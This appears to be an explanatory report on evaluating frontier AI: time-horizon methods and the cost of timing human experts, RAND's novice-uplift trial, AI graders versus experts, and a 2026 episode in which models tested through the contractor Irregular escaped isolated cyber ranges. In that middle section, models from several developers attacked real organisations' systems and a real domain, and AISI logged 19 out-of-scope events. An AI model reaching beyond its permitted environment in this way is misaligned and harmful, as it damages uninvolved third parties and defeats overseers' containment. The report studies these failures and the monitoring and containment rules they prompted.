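The human times matter far more when evaluators combine many tasks into a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the method. METR runs a model about eight times on each task, then fits a logistic curve to the success rates against the logarithm of the human times. The curve can be written as

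P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. AISI reports the horizon at 80% reliability instead, which is *h* × 4^(−1/β), or a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. It estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

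*t* should come from people doing the task. A review of METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describes how METR paid people extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. METR then took the geometric mean of the successful times. Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter. If one person finishes in 4 hours, another finishes in 8, and a third runs out of time but would have needed 16, the geometric mean of all three times is 8 hours, but METR would record 5.7.

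A table in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that METR did not time people on all of the long tasks in its original suite, although the review implies that it timed them on all 170 tasks. The share of long tasks with measured times has since fallen.

| Task suite | Tasks of eight hours or more | Long tasks timed with people |
|---|---|---|
| METR, original suite | 14 | 6 |
| METR, January 2026 | 31 | 5 |
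| AISI, narrow cyber suite | 6 | Exact number not given; "only a few" baselines |

METR's tasks test software engineering and research, while AISI's suite consists of self-contained cyber tasks. AISI has timed experts on over a third of the suite and uses expert estimates for the rest. Both organisations have the fewest measurements for the longest tasks, the range where the newest models' time horizons fall. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR could say only that an early version of Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

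### What a twofold error does

The formula contains human time only as the ratio *t*/*h*, so if every recorded time is twice the true time, the fitted horizon also doubles. Multiplying all the times by *c* shifts the horizon by log₂(*c*) doublings.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a 50% error in human task times moves the date at which models reach any given horizon by 2.7 months, a twofold error by 4.7 months, and a fourfold error by 9.4 months. Omitting a single model could change the estimated doubling time to anything from 4.1 to 5.0 months.

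If task lengths are all wrong by the same factor, the estimated doubling time stays the same and only the dates shift. The estimated doubling time changes if the error is greater for long tasks, whose lengths evaluators mostly estimate rather than measure. Suppose the horizon grows from one hour to eight in 14.1 months, or three doublings of 4.7 months each. If the one-hour tasks are right but the eight-hour tasks really take four hours, there were only two doublings, and the true doubling time is about 7 months. If they really take 16 hours, there were four doublings, and the true doubling time is about 3.5 months. An error of this kind could be nearly as large as the apparent acceleration between November 2025 and February 2026, when AISI's own estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7.

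These calculations assume that the time estimates are all too high or all too low. If the estimates for AISI's six long tasks were each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the error in their average would typically be about 0.4 doublings, or 1.9 months. But if the same few professionals estimated all six, they probably tended to err in the same direction, and less of the error would cancel.

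Human times distorted the result in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which relied heavily on "first blood" times, the time the first team in a hacking competition took to solve a problem. A typical expert takes longer. Peters found a 50% horizon of about six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, while METR's original suite gave 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 86 for Claude Opus 4. Peters accepted that the choice of times could be a significant reason for the gap. It is probably not the only one, because the two suites tested different skills, and a typical expert would have to be about 15 times slower than the winners to explain the whole gap. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), Peters also acknowledged that the earlier human times had relied on AI assistance instead of professional baselines.

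METR's revision of its task suite shows that even careful estimates can change a lot. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated the human completion times for 26 others. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and random noise, so the corrected human times explain only part of them.

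### The price of 600 hours

Timing three professionals on each of ten tasks as long as "The Last Ones", at 20 hours each, would take 10 × 20 × 3 = 600 hours.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such a professional at $60 an hour, or $36,000 for the 600 hours. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, a job listing with AI-generated text, offered up to $100 an hour for this kind of work, which would bring the total to up to $60,000. Lin and colleagues paid their own participants a flat $2,000 for at least 10 hours, or up to $200 an hour. Even at that rate, the total would be $120,000, less than a third of the estimated cost of the Virology Capabilities Test.

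Some people won't finish. If half fail, the evaluator needs 60 attempts to get 30 solve times, and the bill could double. Three people per task is also few, given how much solve times vary. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (2026), people of intermediate skill took an average of 7.7 hours on the hardest of five challenges, with a standard deviation of 9.1 hours. Professionals may vary less, and errors in the time estimates for single tasks would partly cancel across ten tasks.

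Finding experts looks harder than paying them. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, asked experts for at least 6 to 12 hours each, too little to finish one 20-hour task, and hoped for 30 or more from those with the right skills. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus's published study involved ten professional experts. At 30 hours each, they would have supplied 300 hours, half of what the ten long tasks need. The study estimated that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, a month longer than AISI's February figure.

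Lin and colleagues also tested ten professionals, recruited through word of mouth, security communities and professional organisations. All ten people they selected appear in the results, so apparently nobody dropped out. The participants looked for weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The best AI agent outscored nine of the ten professionals. The professionals' scores ranged from 25 to 111, so the choice of baseliners matters here too.

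This design saved the cost of building a range, but it lost the automatic scoring. Nobody had planted the weaknesses, so the researchers had to confirm each finding with the university's IT staff and decide how much it was worth, which Lin and colleagues call "inherently subjective". A team member also watched the AI agents the whole time in case they damaged something. Trinity, the Stanford group behind the study, has offered baseliners the same $2,000 for about 10 hours in an undated advertisement, *Calling for top cyber talent*, and has also sought collaborators there to design new challenges.

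More accurate timing of the present suites wouldn't show where Mythos Preview starts to fail, because the model solves all six of AISI's long tasks every time. Finding that point requires longer tasks, which are much more expensive to time. The contractor Irregular says in *Introducing SOLVE+* that a full offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months. Timing three people on one four-week task would take 480 hours. Ten such tasks would take 4,800 hours and cost $480,000 at $100 an hour. Few professionals could leave their jobs for a month to take part.

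Evaluators have tried to get human times more cheaply. Anthropic entered Claude in public hacking competitions against students, professional researchers and other AI teams. This provides a human comparison without recruiting anyone, although the organisers choose the tasks and the opponents' skill varies widely. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes an attempt to predict human times from model performance, and includes instructions for having a language model estimate the times directly. Both kinds of estimate have to be checked against measured times, and very few exist for tasks longer than eight hours. A time horizon based on such predictions could also be circular, because it would partly measure how closely a new model resembles older ones.

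### RAND's trial with 157 people

Timing professionals doesn't show whether a model helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this question that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three multi-stage challenges, half of them with leading AI models of 2025. The participants were novices and more technical people below expert level, so the trial didn't have to recruit the most sought-after professionals as subjects. RAND's summary doesn't give participants' pay or the number who dropped out.

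RAND's study took much less time than Active Site's trial, which had almost the same number of participants. RAND gave each person eight hours, so together they spent at most about 1,260 hours on the challenges, compared with 22,600 hours in Active Site's laboratory.

The results were also inconclusive. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but RAND found the effects on completion generally insignificant. Almost no one finished the harder challenges with or without AI. If half of the participants were novices and about 40% of those novices finished the easiest challenge (both invented figures), the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, so even an 18-point gain could be due to chance.

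Safeguards may have hidden some of AI's benefit. Half of the participants using AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up requests. Active Site's participants used models without the safety classifiers, so the two trials didn't measure quite the same thing.

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND could test the newer models quickly because the challenges were already built and the retest needed no new participants. But the retest measured an agent working almost alone, not novices using one. The researchers had to deal with processes that hung, and one model used progress that another had left behind,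 so at least one run didn't start from scratch.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and AISI also plans defended ranges. These will need more expert time. Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests are much more expensive to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Human defenders would have to be on duty for every attempt, and AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at "The Last Ones". A stronger team of defenders would also make the same model look less dangerous.

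## One contractor behind several laboratories' cyber tests: Irregular in 2026

AI developers can pay a contractor to build and run cyber tests, much as they buy biology questions from SecureBio. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during such tests. All four had used the same contractor, Irregular.

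### A firm of about 40 people

Dan Lahav, who had done AI research at IBM, and Omer Nevo, from Google's research department, founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs. They met at debating championships, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. That article cites an estimate of about 35 employees, while *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, a New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express, gives roughly 45.

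Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes a platform for simulations that test how far a model could help an attacker and how well it resists attacks on itself. In a typical test, Irregular tells the model to attack a target inside an isolated network and scores its performance. Sometimes the target is impossible to reach, and Irregular instead scores the techniques the model tries.

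Irregular says OpenAI's system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 cite its evaluations, and that Google DeepMind researchers used its platform for a paper on AI cyberattacks. It also says it helps the UK government assess the cyber abilities of frontier models. Globes also lists Claude 4 among the models whose testing Irregular says it has influenced.

Irregular has far more money than the organisations that run biology tests. In a press release, Irregular (2025) announced $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and said it already had millions in annual revenue. The $80 million is about 42 times the cost of the Active Site trial and roughly $2 million for each Irregular employee. Lack of money therefore doesn't explain why the firm is small. It may have struggled to find qualified people or preferred to stay small, since it advertises itself as a "small, talent-dense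 team".

### Four developers, seven weeks

The disclosures began on 21 July, when OpenAI reported an incident that did not involve Irregular. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found three incidents in six runs, all involving Irregular's environment. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

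| Developer | Disclosed | When the tests took place | Models | What they reached | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | April at the earliest | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model | Three organisations | A misunderstanding with Irregular left internet access open |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Not stated | Not named | One website | A misconfigured test environment had internet access |
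| Meta | 6 August | Not stated | Muse Spark 1.1 | One outside service | Similar to the earlier cases, without details |
| Anthropic | September | January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside systems | A misconfiguration left internet access open |
| Google | 18 September | May | Gemini | Three companies' systems | Irregular said it was the same issue |

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the same contradiction between the instructions and the environment. One of Irregular's fictional target companies turned out to share its name with a real domain, and some models attacked that domain instead of the simulated company.

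Meta published the least. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) named the model, and Meta promised a full retrospective. Google's disclosure came last, seven weeks after Anthropic's first. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Irregular then confirmed it had told the relevant developers in late July.

The numbers stated in the table add up to eight victims, but some are probably the same organisation, because models from several customers attacked the domain with the matching name. Irregular hasn't published a total. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a spokesperson declined in August to say whether the problem had affected other clients, and Google's name became public six weeks later.

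### One fault or several

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario and argues that they are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with this, because each of its first three incidents came from a different fictional scenario and only one involved the matching name. The three incidents had the open internet connection in common.

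Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, makes a similar point in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He objects that several incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents, and complains that Irregular's account contains nothing an outsider could check.

The fault also lasted longer than the first disclosures suggested. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, when it collected records for an outside review and discovered a set its first search had missed. At least one test built by Irregular therefore had an open connection about six months before either company noticed the problem.

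Irregular gives two reasons why this behavior was hard to spot. Models went after real targets in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 10% chance of finding a case (1 − 0.9999^1000), and would have had to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If each took a security professional ten minutes, reading them all would take 5,000 hours, more than eight times the 600 hours needed to time three people on each of ten 20-hour tasks.

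Ten minutes is also optimistic, because Anthropic's affected runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic used automated searches for its review and later extended them to 481 million transcripts from testing and training. It found no further cases of similar severity.

However, discovering that a machine was online didn't require reading thousands of logs. Anthropic lists a careful check of internet access before the tests as one of the measures that it or Irregular could have taken. An ordinary engineer can do this in much less time than it takes to build a scenario. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec was unimpressed by Irregular's remarks about the difficulty of monitoring, which he considers "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

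Lahav has since blamed human error and time pressure. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, which covers a 3 November conference, he says that staff had not set up the isolation as intended and that the fix was "actually very straightforward". Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on at least two models. The developers set those deadlines, so a contractor with twice as many experts would face the same ones. More staff would help only if some of their time went to checking the configuration.

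The open connection may also have affected the test results. Downloading tools or looking up techniques could give a model unintended help, and targeting the wrong company could cost it time on the task. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions correcting a published score in its account of the incidents. Any distortion would have affected several developers' results, as with a mistake in SecureBio's answer key.

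### What stopped and what resumed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and resumed the internal ones fairly soon. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced on 31 August that the external ones had resumed too, so the external pause lasted at most 39 days. Reuters quotes the company describing the pause as "several weeks".

At Irregular's usual turnaround, one team working without a break could have completed between 13 and 19 rounds of testing in 39 days. This is an upper limit, and Anthropic may have planned far fewer tests for those weeks. Anthropic hasn't named an evaluation that it delayed or a firm that took over Irregular's work. OpenAI reported that Irregular had paused the evaluations concerned, but not for how long.

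The effect on tests that need the internet may have lasted longer. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tests and would not restore it until it had a new way to contain them. Irregular argues that some scenarios are less realistic without the internet, because real attackers use it. Developers could therefore still buy tests from Irregular, but not those that most resemble a real attack.

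There was good reason for caution. When AISI deliberately gave models internet access on its own cyber ranges in late July, it identified 19 events in which they went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. AISI noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour. The case is not fully comparable to Irregular's, since AISI knew its models were online and could watch for trouble. Still, it suggests that controlled internet access is workable with good monitoring, which requires staff.

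Anthropic now asks all outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Let the model try to escape from the test environment first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look outside the permitted area.
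- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor each run as it happens, end it if the model goes out of bounds, and alert a person.

Several of these take up expert time that contractors didn't have to spend before, and the extra work favours established firms. Suppose the checks for one test environment take 40 hours, an invented figure. If one round of checks can serve every customer, a contractor that sells the test to four developers spends ten hours per customer, while a newcomer with a single customer spends all 40 on that one. Rules meant to make contractors safer could therefore leave developers with fewer contractors to choose from.

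On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published similar advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations, including contractors, that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident. Irregular promised a white paper on safe testing in August, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early November.

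Irregular's customers have mostly stood by it. OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they would keep working with the firm. On 23 September, less than a week after Google's disclosure, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported a new funding round at more than three times the previous year's valuation of $450 million.

Demand for other evaluators has grown. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking support from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, after pledging to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. It remains unclear who will pay for this and how much access the evaluators will have. The failure at Irregular has also created more work for METR, which had already agreed to spend at least eight weeks investigating Anthropic's four incidents.

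### Were there other firms to choose from?

The Next Web argued in August that "the concentration is the risk, not the misconfiguration." Its article wrongly counted OpenAI's Hugging Face breach as one of Irregular's failures, but the argument doesn't depend on that example. If only a few teams can build such tests, developers have to share those teams, and one team's mistake reaches several developers at once. Six weeks later, Constantin wrote in the same publication and treated the incidents mainly as a failure of containment and supplier management. On that reading, developers may have had other options and chosen Irregular because it was good, familiar or convenient.

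Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the startup Von, gives the most direct testimony of a shortage. In Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's coverage, he calls Irregular one of the few organisations with the technical skill to do this work at the highest level, along with METR and Apollo Research. But he doesn't say how many there are, and the three aren't obviously interchangeable. METR is best known for measuring time horizons and Apollo for studying whether models deceive people, so a developer that wants a simulated attack on a company network in three days may not be able to get one from either.

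Other organisations do parts of Irregular's job. SpecterOps helped build AISI's ranges and sells ready-made scenarios. AISI tests models from several developers, but it is a government body, so a company can't simply hire it. Gray Swan, a firm in Pittsburgh, attacks leading models before release to find their weaknesses. In response to the incidents, its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, suggested that the whole field probably needs new best practices.

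Developers also appear to have had alternatives to Irregular. Anthropic calls it "one of our third-party evaluation partners", and OpenAI calls it one of its external cyber testing partners. Anthropic's new rules apply to every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, which implies that there are several. The incident reports don't list them all, so it isn't clear whether any of the others could have replaced Irregular or whether they do narrower jobs.

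Trust could limit developers' choice of contractor as much as skill does. These contractors handle unreleased models with reduced safeguards, which a developer won't give to a firm it doesn't trust. When Sequoia invested in Irregular, it praised the company's "unprecedented access" inside frontier AI companies, according to Bloomberg. A competitor with equally good hackers but no such access would be at a disadvantage, and would struggle to gain access without first having customers. This would produce the same concentration even if there were plenty of qualified people.

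Anthropic says it uses outside partners because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone, and because their assessments are independent. Each developer gets some variety and independence by hiring Irregular. But when four developers all hire it, the field gets less variety than it would from four different contractors.

Spreading the work over more contractors would make a complete stoppage of testing less likely, but would not by itself reduce the total amount of disruption. Suppose that each contractor has a 10% chance per year of a fault that stops its testing, and that the faults are independent. If four developers share one contractor, there is a 10% chance that all four lose their tests in the same year. If each has its own, that chance falls to 0.01%, but the chance that at least one developer is interrupted rises to 34%. The average number of developers interrupted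 is 0.4 a year in both cases. It would be higher with separate contractors if four small firms made more mistakes than one larger firm.

Sharing a contractor also helped spread the warning. OpenAI heard about its incident from Irregular two days after Anthropic had raised the alarm. If the two companies had used separate contractors, a fault at OpenAI's supplier could have gone unnoticed for longer, because nobody would have had a particular reason to look there. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes a cheaper protection: keeping a record of the configuration used in every evaluation, so that a customer could find out months later whether a newly discovered fault had affected its tests.

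System cards could settle much of the question if they stated, for each outside cyber test, who built the environment, who ran it, whether the model was unreleased and had reduced safeguards, and how long the work took. A shortage of capable teams would be a poor explanation for the shared fault if five or six firms turned out to be running multi-stage attacks for at least one leading developer. If only Irregular and AISI were doing so, a shortage would be a good explanation, although low demand or restricted access could also have kept others out.

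After the incidents, Anthropic paused all external cyber tests of its unreleased models, so no rival could have stepped in for Irregular there. OpenAI announced no such general pause, which makes it a better case for judging whether other firms had spare capacity. If another firm did Irregular's kind of test for OpenAI within a month or two, that would suggest spare capacity existed. A gap in testing would be harder to interpret, since OpenAI might have decided to wait for Irregular.

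Procurement records would reveal even more, because they would show whether the developers had asked other firms before choosing Irregular, and whether those firms had declined for lack of staff, failed a security review or lost on price. If Irregular raises the new money and still can't fill its vacancies at high salaries, the shortage of experts is probably real. If it quickly doubles in size, the people were available and nobody had hired them for this work.

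On the public evidence, a failure to check the internet connection is enough to explain the incidents, and the shared contractor explains why they affected four developers. It has not been proven that a shortage of experts led all four to use that contractor.

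## Saving expert time with automatic scoring and AI graders

When qualified experts are scarce, evaluators can try to use less expert time. They can set tasks that a program can check, have a language model apply a rubric that experts wrote, or have the model grade everything while experts check a sample. Each method still requires substantial work from experts.

### Tasks that a program can check

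Liu and colleagues recommend scoring by algorithm rather than by human or AI graders, because an algorithm gives the same result every time and can keep up with new models. For ABC-Bench, they ran eight models ten times on each of three tasks, or 240 runs, without needing a biologist to grade the submissions. In the Fragment Design task, for example, a program checks whether the DNA pieces fit together into the target sequence and whether a commercial supplier could make them.

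Experts still had to devise the tasks, turn "a good design" into conditions that a program can test, and supply the human scores. Someone also had to check whether the scripts work on a real robot, which the team did three times with OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A person described the set-up to the model, loaded its script and reported any error messages until the script ran. The DNA assembled correctly all three times. This is encouraging, but a method that works only 37% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding all three times.

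The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues suspect it didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it had to fix every error before the robot would start. So the automatic score may understate what the model can do with a patient helper.

Automatic scoring also limits what a test can cover. Liu and colleagues say the most important gap in ABC-Bench's coverage is that a model can largely solve its tasks by writing code. They would also like to know whether a model can find weaknesses in the wider procedures for screening DNA orders, which is much harder to score with a script.

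Evaluators can sometimes make a judgement easier to score by limiting the possible answers. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), 14 experts wrote 107 tasks that test whether an AI agent recognises a biosecurity risk. In one format, the agent must answer "accept" or "refuse" and pick its reasons from a fixed list. This makes scoring easy, but the instructions have to warn the agent that the task may raise a concern, even though noticing the concern is part of the test. The other format gives no warning, but grading it requires a two-stage review of everything the agent did.

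### AI graders that apply a rubric

Long answers need a grader that can interpret text. Wallace and colleagues describe long-form questions on biological threats that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific. A language model grades the answers using a detailed rubric for each question. The experts do their work only once, because the AI grader can then mark every new model's answers.

Using AI graders saves the least time where experts are rarest, as on World-Class Biology, because the same few specialists must check whether the grader applied the rubrics properly.

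Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, went further and had the AI write its own checklist for each question. They tested 31 AI systems on 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 fields. They say limits on expert time and the research budget made it "practically infeasible" for experts to annotate all the responses. Instead, three doctoral candidates in the relevant field assessed each response in a sample of 173.

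Annotating a response took 1.47 hours on average, before quality checks. The 19 standard language models in the study refused an average of 52% of the hazardous questions. If each model received all 2,400 questions, about 21,800 answers would remain after refusals. Having one expert annotate each answer would take 32,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work.

Annotation was slow partly because the experts had to check the facts and then turn the harmful content into an action guide of at least 200 words before scoring it. Grading by hand this way creates new hazardous documents, which is a reason to automate it even when experts are available.

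An openly available model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored the responses in the main study. It began by searching for evidence and writing a ten-item checklist of what a workable answer would contain, marking the items without which the whole procedure would fail. It compared the response with the checklist and rated its executability, E, from 1 to 4. It then picked out up to ten technical claims, searched for each one to see how easily the public could find it, and rated the response's "net-new risk", N, from 1 to 4. The final score is

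S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

where H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5, and R is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. A response with E = 3 and N = 1 to a question of severity 4 therefore scores 2 out of a possible 5.

Three other AI models set H by majority vote, and experts decided when the models tied or refused to answer. On a sample of 360 questions, the models' vote matched the experts' rating 91% of the time and was never more than one level off. Setting H is easier than judging a response, because much of it is looking up which legal control list a substance is on.

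### How well AI graders agree with experts

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison, limited to chemistry and biology. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 responses for how usable the hazardous content was, without seeing the AI grader's scores. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model.

The table compares both studies' AI graders with their experts. The figures for Jin and colleagues are intraclass correlations, and those for Li and colleagues are quadratic weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement, but they are not interchangeable, so comparisons are safest within a study. The AI grader in the rows for Li and colleagues is Gemini 3.1 Pro.

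| What the graders scored | Responses | Experts with one another | AI grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues: usable harm | 50 | 0.853 | 0.506 |
| Li and colleagues: executability, AI asked directly | 173 | 0.820 | 0.548 |
| Li and colleagues: executability, full method | 173 | 0.820 | 0.764 |
| Li and colleagues: net-new risk, AI asked directly | 173 | 0.775 | 0.397 |
| Li and colleagues: net-new risk, full method | 173 | 0.775 | 0.722 |

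In these studies, an AI grader that only reads a response and rates it is a poor substitute for an expert. Graders come close to matching experts when the job is split into smaller questions and they can search for evidence. Smaller questions also helped the experts, whose agreement with one another was only 0.571 when they had to rate overall harm with a single number.

The choice of grader matters about as much as the method. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, agreement on executability was 0.296 with a direct question and 0.541 with the full method. Qwen, the grader in their main study, reached 0.742 on both ratings. An outdated grader therefore probably explains part of the weak result in Jin and colleagues' study.

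Li and colleagues' headline figure of 0.774 for the final score is harder to interpret, because the question's severity is presumably part of both the experts' score and the AI's, which would raise the agreement between them. The 173 responses also cover a range of fields, so fewer concern biology or chemistry.

An AI grader can rank responses sensibly and still misjudge how dangerous they are. GPT-4o-mini's ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the experts', but its scores averaged 18.4 points higher than theirs on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues therefore use it only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. A developer that compared such scores with a fixed threshold could easily reach the wrong decision. GPT-4o-mini also scored responses from GPT models, its own family, 7.9 points above the average of five other AI graders, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other families.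 Higher scores mean more danger in this test, so the bias made OpenAI's models look more dangerous.

Li and colleagues also tested whether AI graders detect fatal mistakes. They changed critical values in responses to 200 harmful questions so that the procedures would no longer work. When Qwen rated overall harm directly, the score fell by only 1.6%, while the score from the full method fell by 27%. Adding irrelevant pseudoscience raised the direct score by 17% and the full method's score by 1.4%.

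High agreement can also hide missed failures. In *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark on analysing biological images, an AI grader agreed with a cell biologist on 97% of the critical items. But the biologist failed only 8 of those 221 items, and the AI caught four of those failures. A grader that passed every item would have agreed 96% of the time. The AI also declined to judge a fifth of all items. The biologist could decide 163 of these and failed 67, so the items left for the expert were the most likely to contain problems.

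Agreement rates also depend on how a study defines agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which AI graders agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time. One grader matched at least one expert on 83% of items, but matched the majority of experts on only 51%. Perfect agreement would be an unreasonable standard, since in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), people who graded the same question twice gave the same mark only 82% of the time.

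Cyber grading looks easier to automate. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well AI agents respond to a break-in. A security expert graded work at 60 checkpoints, and the AI graders agreed closely with the expert (weighted kappa 0.94). This was only one expert, but whether an agent found how the intruder got in is probably a more factual question than how much a paragraph would help a poisoner.

### AI grades every plan, experts grade some

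Gupta and colleagues propose a hybrid in which experts check an AI's initial scores, but warn that it would need careful calibration against fully human grading to avoid systematic bias. Seeing the AI's score first may also sway an expert towards it, so it is safer to have experts grade without seeing it.

*LabCompiler* (2026), a study of AI systems that interpret laboratory protocols, used harmless material. AI graders scored every response, and two experts independently scored 30% of the responses using the same rubrics. The average expert and AI scores differed by less than two percentage points on every task. *LabCompiler* used the expert scores only to check the AI graders and reported the AI scores, but an evaluator can also use such a sample to correct the AI scores.

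Suppose an AI grades all N plans and experts also grade a random n of them. The evaluator takes the AI's average over all N and adds the average difference, human score minus AI score, from the n. If the AI is consistently two points too generous, the correction removes those two points. The variance of the result is roughly

Var(AI) / N + Var(difference) / n

Amazon's trial produced 709 plans. The other inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose experts grade a fifth of the plans, 142, and the AI grades all of them. Expert and AI scores each have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the differences between them for the same plan have a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the average score estimated from both sets of grades is then 4/709 + 1/142, or about 0.0127. Experts working alone would need to grade 4/0.0127, or about 315 plans, to be as precise.

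With four to six gradings for each of the 142 plans, the experts would do 568 to 852 gradings, instead of at least 2,800 for the whole set. At half an hour each, that is 284 to 426 hours instead of at least 1,400. The result would be less precise than having experts grade every plan, but much better than grading 142 plans and ignoring the rest.

The saving depends on how much the differences vary from plan to plan. It doesn't depend on how large they are on average.

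| Standard deviation of the differences | Human-graded plans needed for the same precision |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 540 |
| 1 | 315 |
| 1.5 | 186 |
| 1.8 | 141 |
| 2 | 118 |

By this formula, the break-even point is about 1.8, beyond which the evaluator would do better without the AI. The formula somewhat understates the gain because it doesn't account for the overlap between the 709 plans and the 142. Including the overlap moves the break-even point to 2, where the differences vary as much as the scores themselves.

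The graders in the two hazard studies can be placed roughly on this scale. If AI and expert scores are equally spread and have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of their differences is 2 × √(2(1 − r)). GPT-4o-mini's rank correlation of 0.63 gives about 1.7, so 142 expert-graded plans would be only as informative as about 150. Li and colleagues' full method had a rank correlation of 0.80 for executability, which gives 1.3 and would make the same sample as informative as nearly 240. The full method would therefore be a real help, but GPT-4o-mini would hardly justify the effort of setting it up.

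Amazon's trial compared plans written with and without a model, and an AI grader might favour prose that resembles its own. A single correction for all 709 plans would leave that bias in the comparison, so the evaluator would have to estimate the difference between AI and expert grades separately for each of the four sets of plans in each of the four domains. That would leave about nine expert-graded plans per set.

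With the same standard deviations, the hybrid's estimate of the difference between 45 plans written from scratch with a model and 90 written without one would have a standard error of about 0.55 points, compared with 0.37 if experts graded every plan. An improvement of one point, about the smallest that Amazon counted as material, would be less than two of the hybrid's standard errors. The hybrid is therefore better suited to tracking an overall average than to deciding a close case in one domain. Experts would also have to grade a new sample whenever the AI grader changed, and probably for each new model tested.

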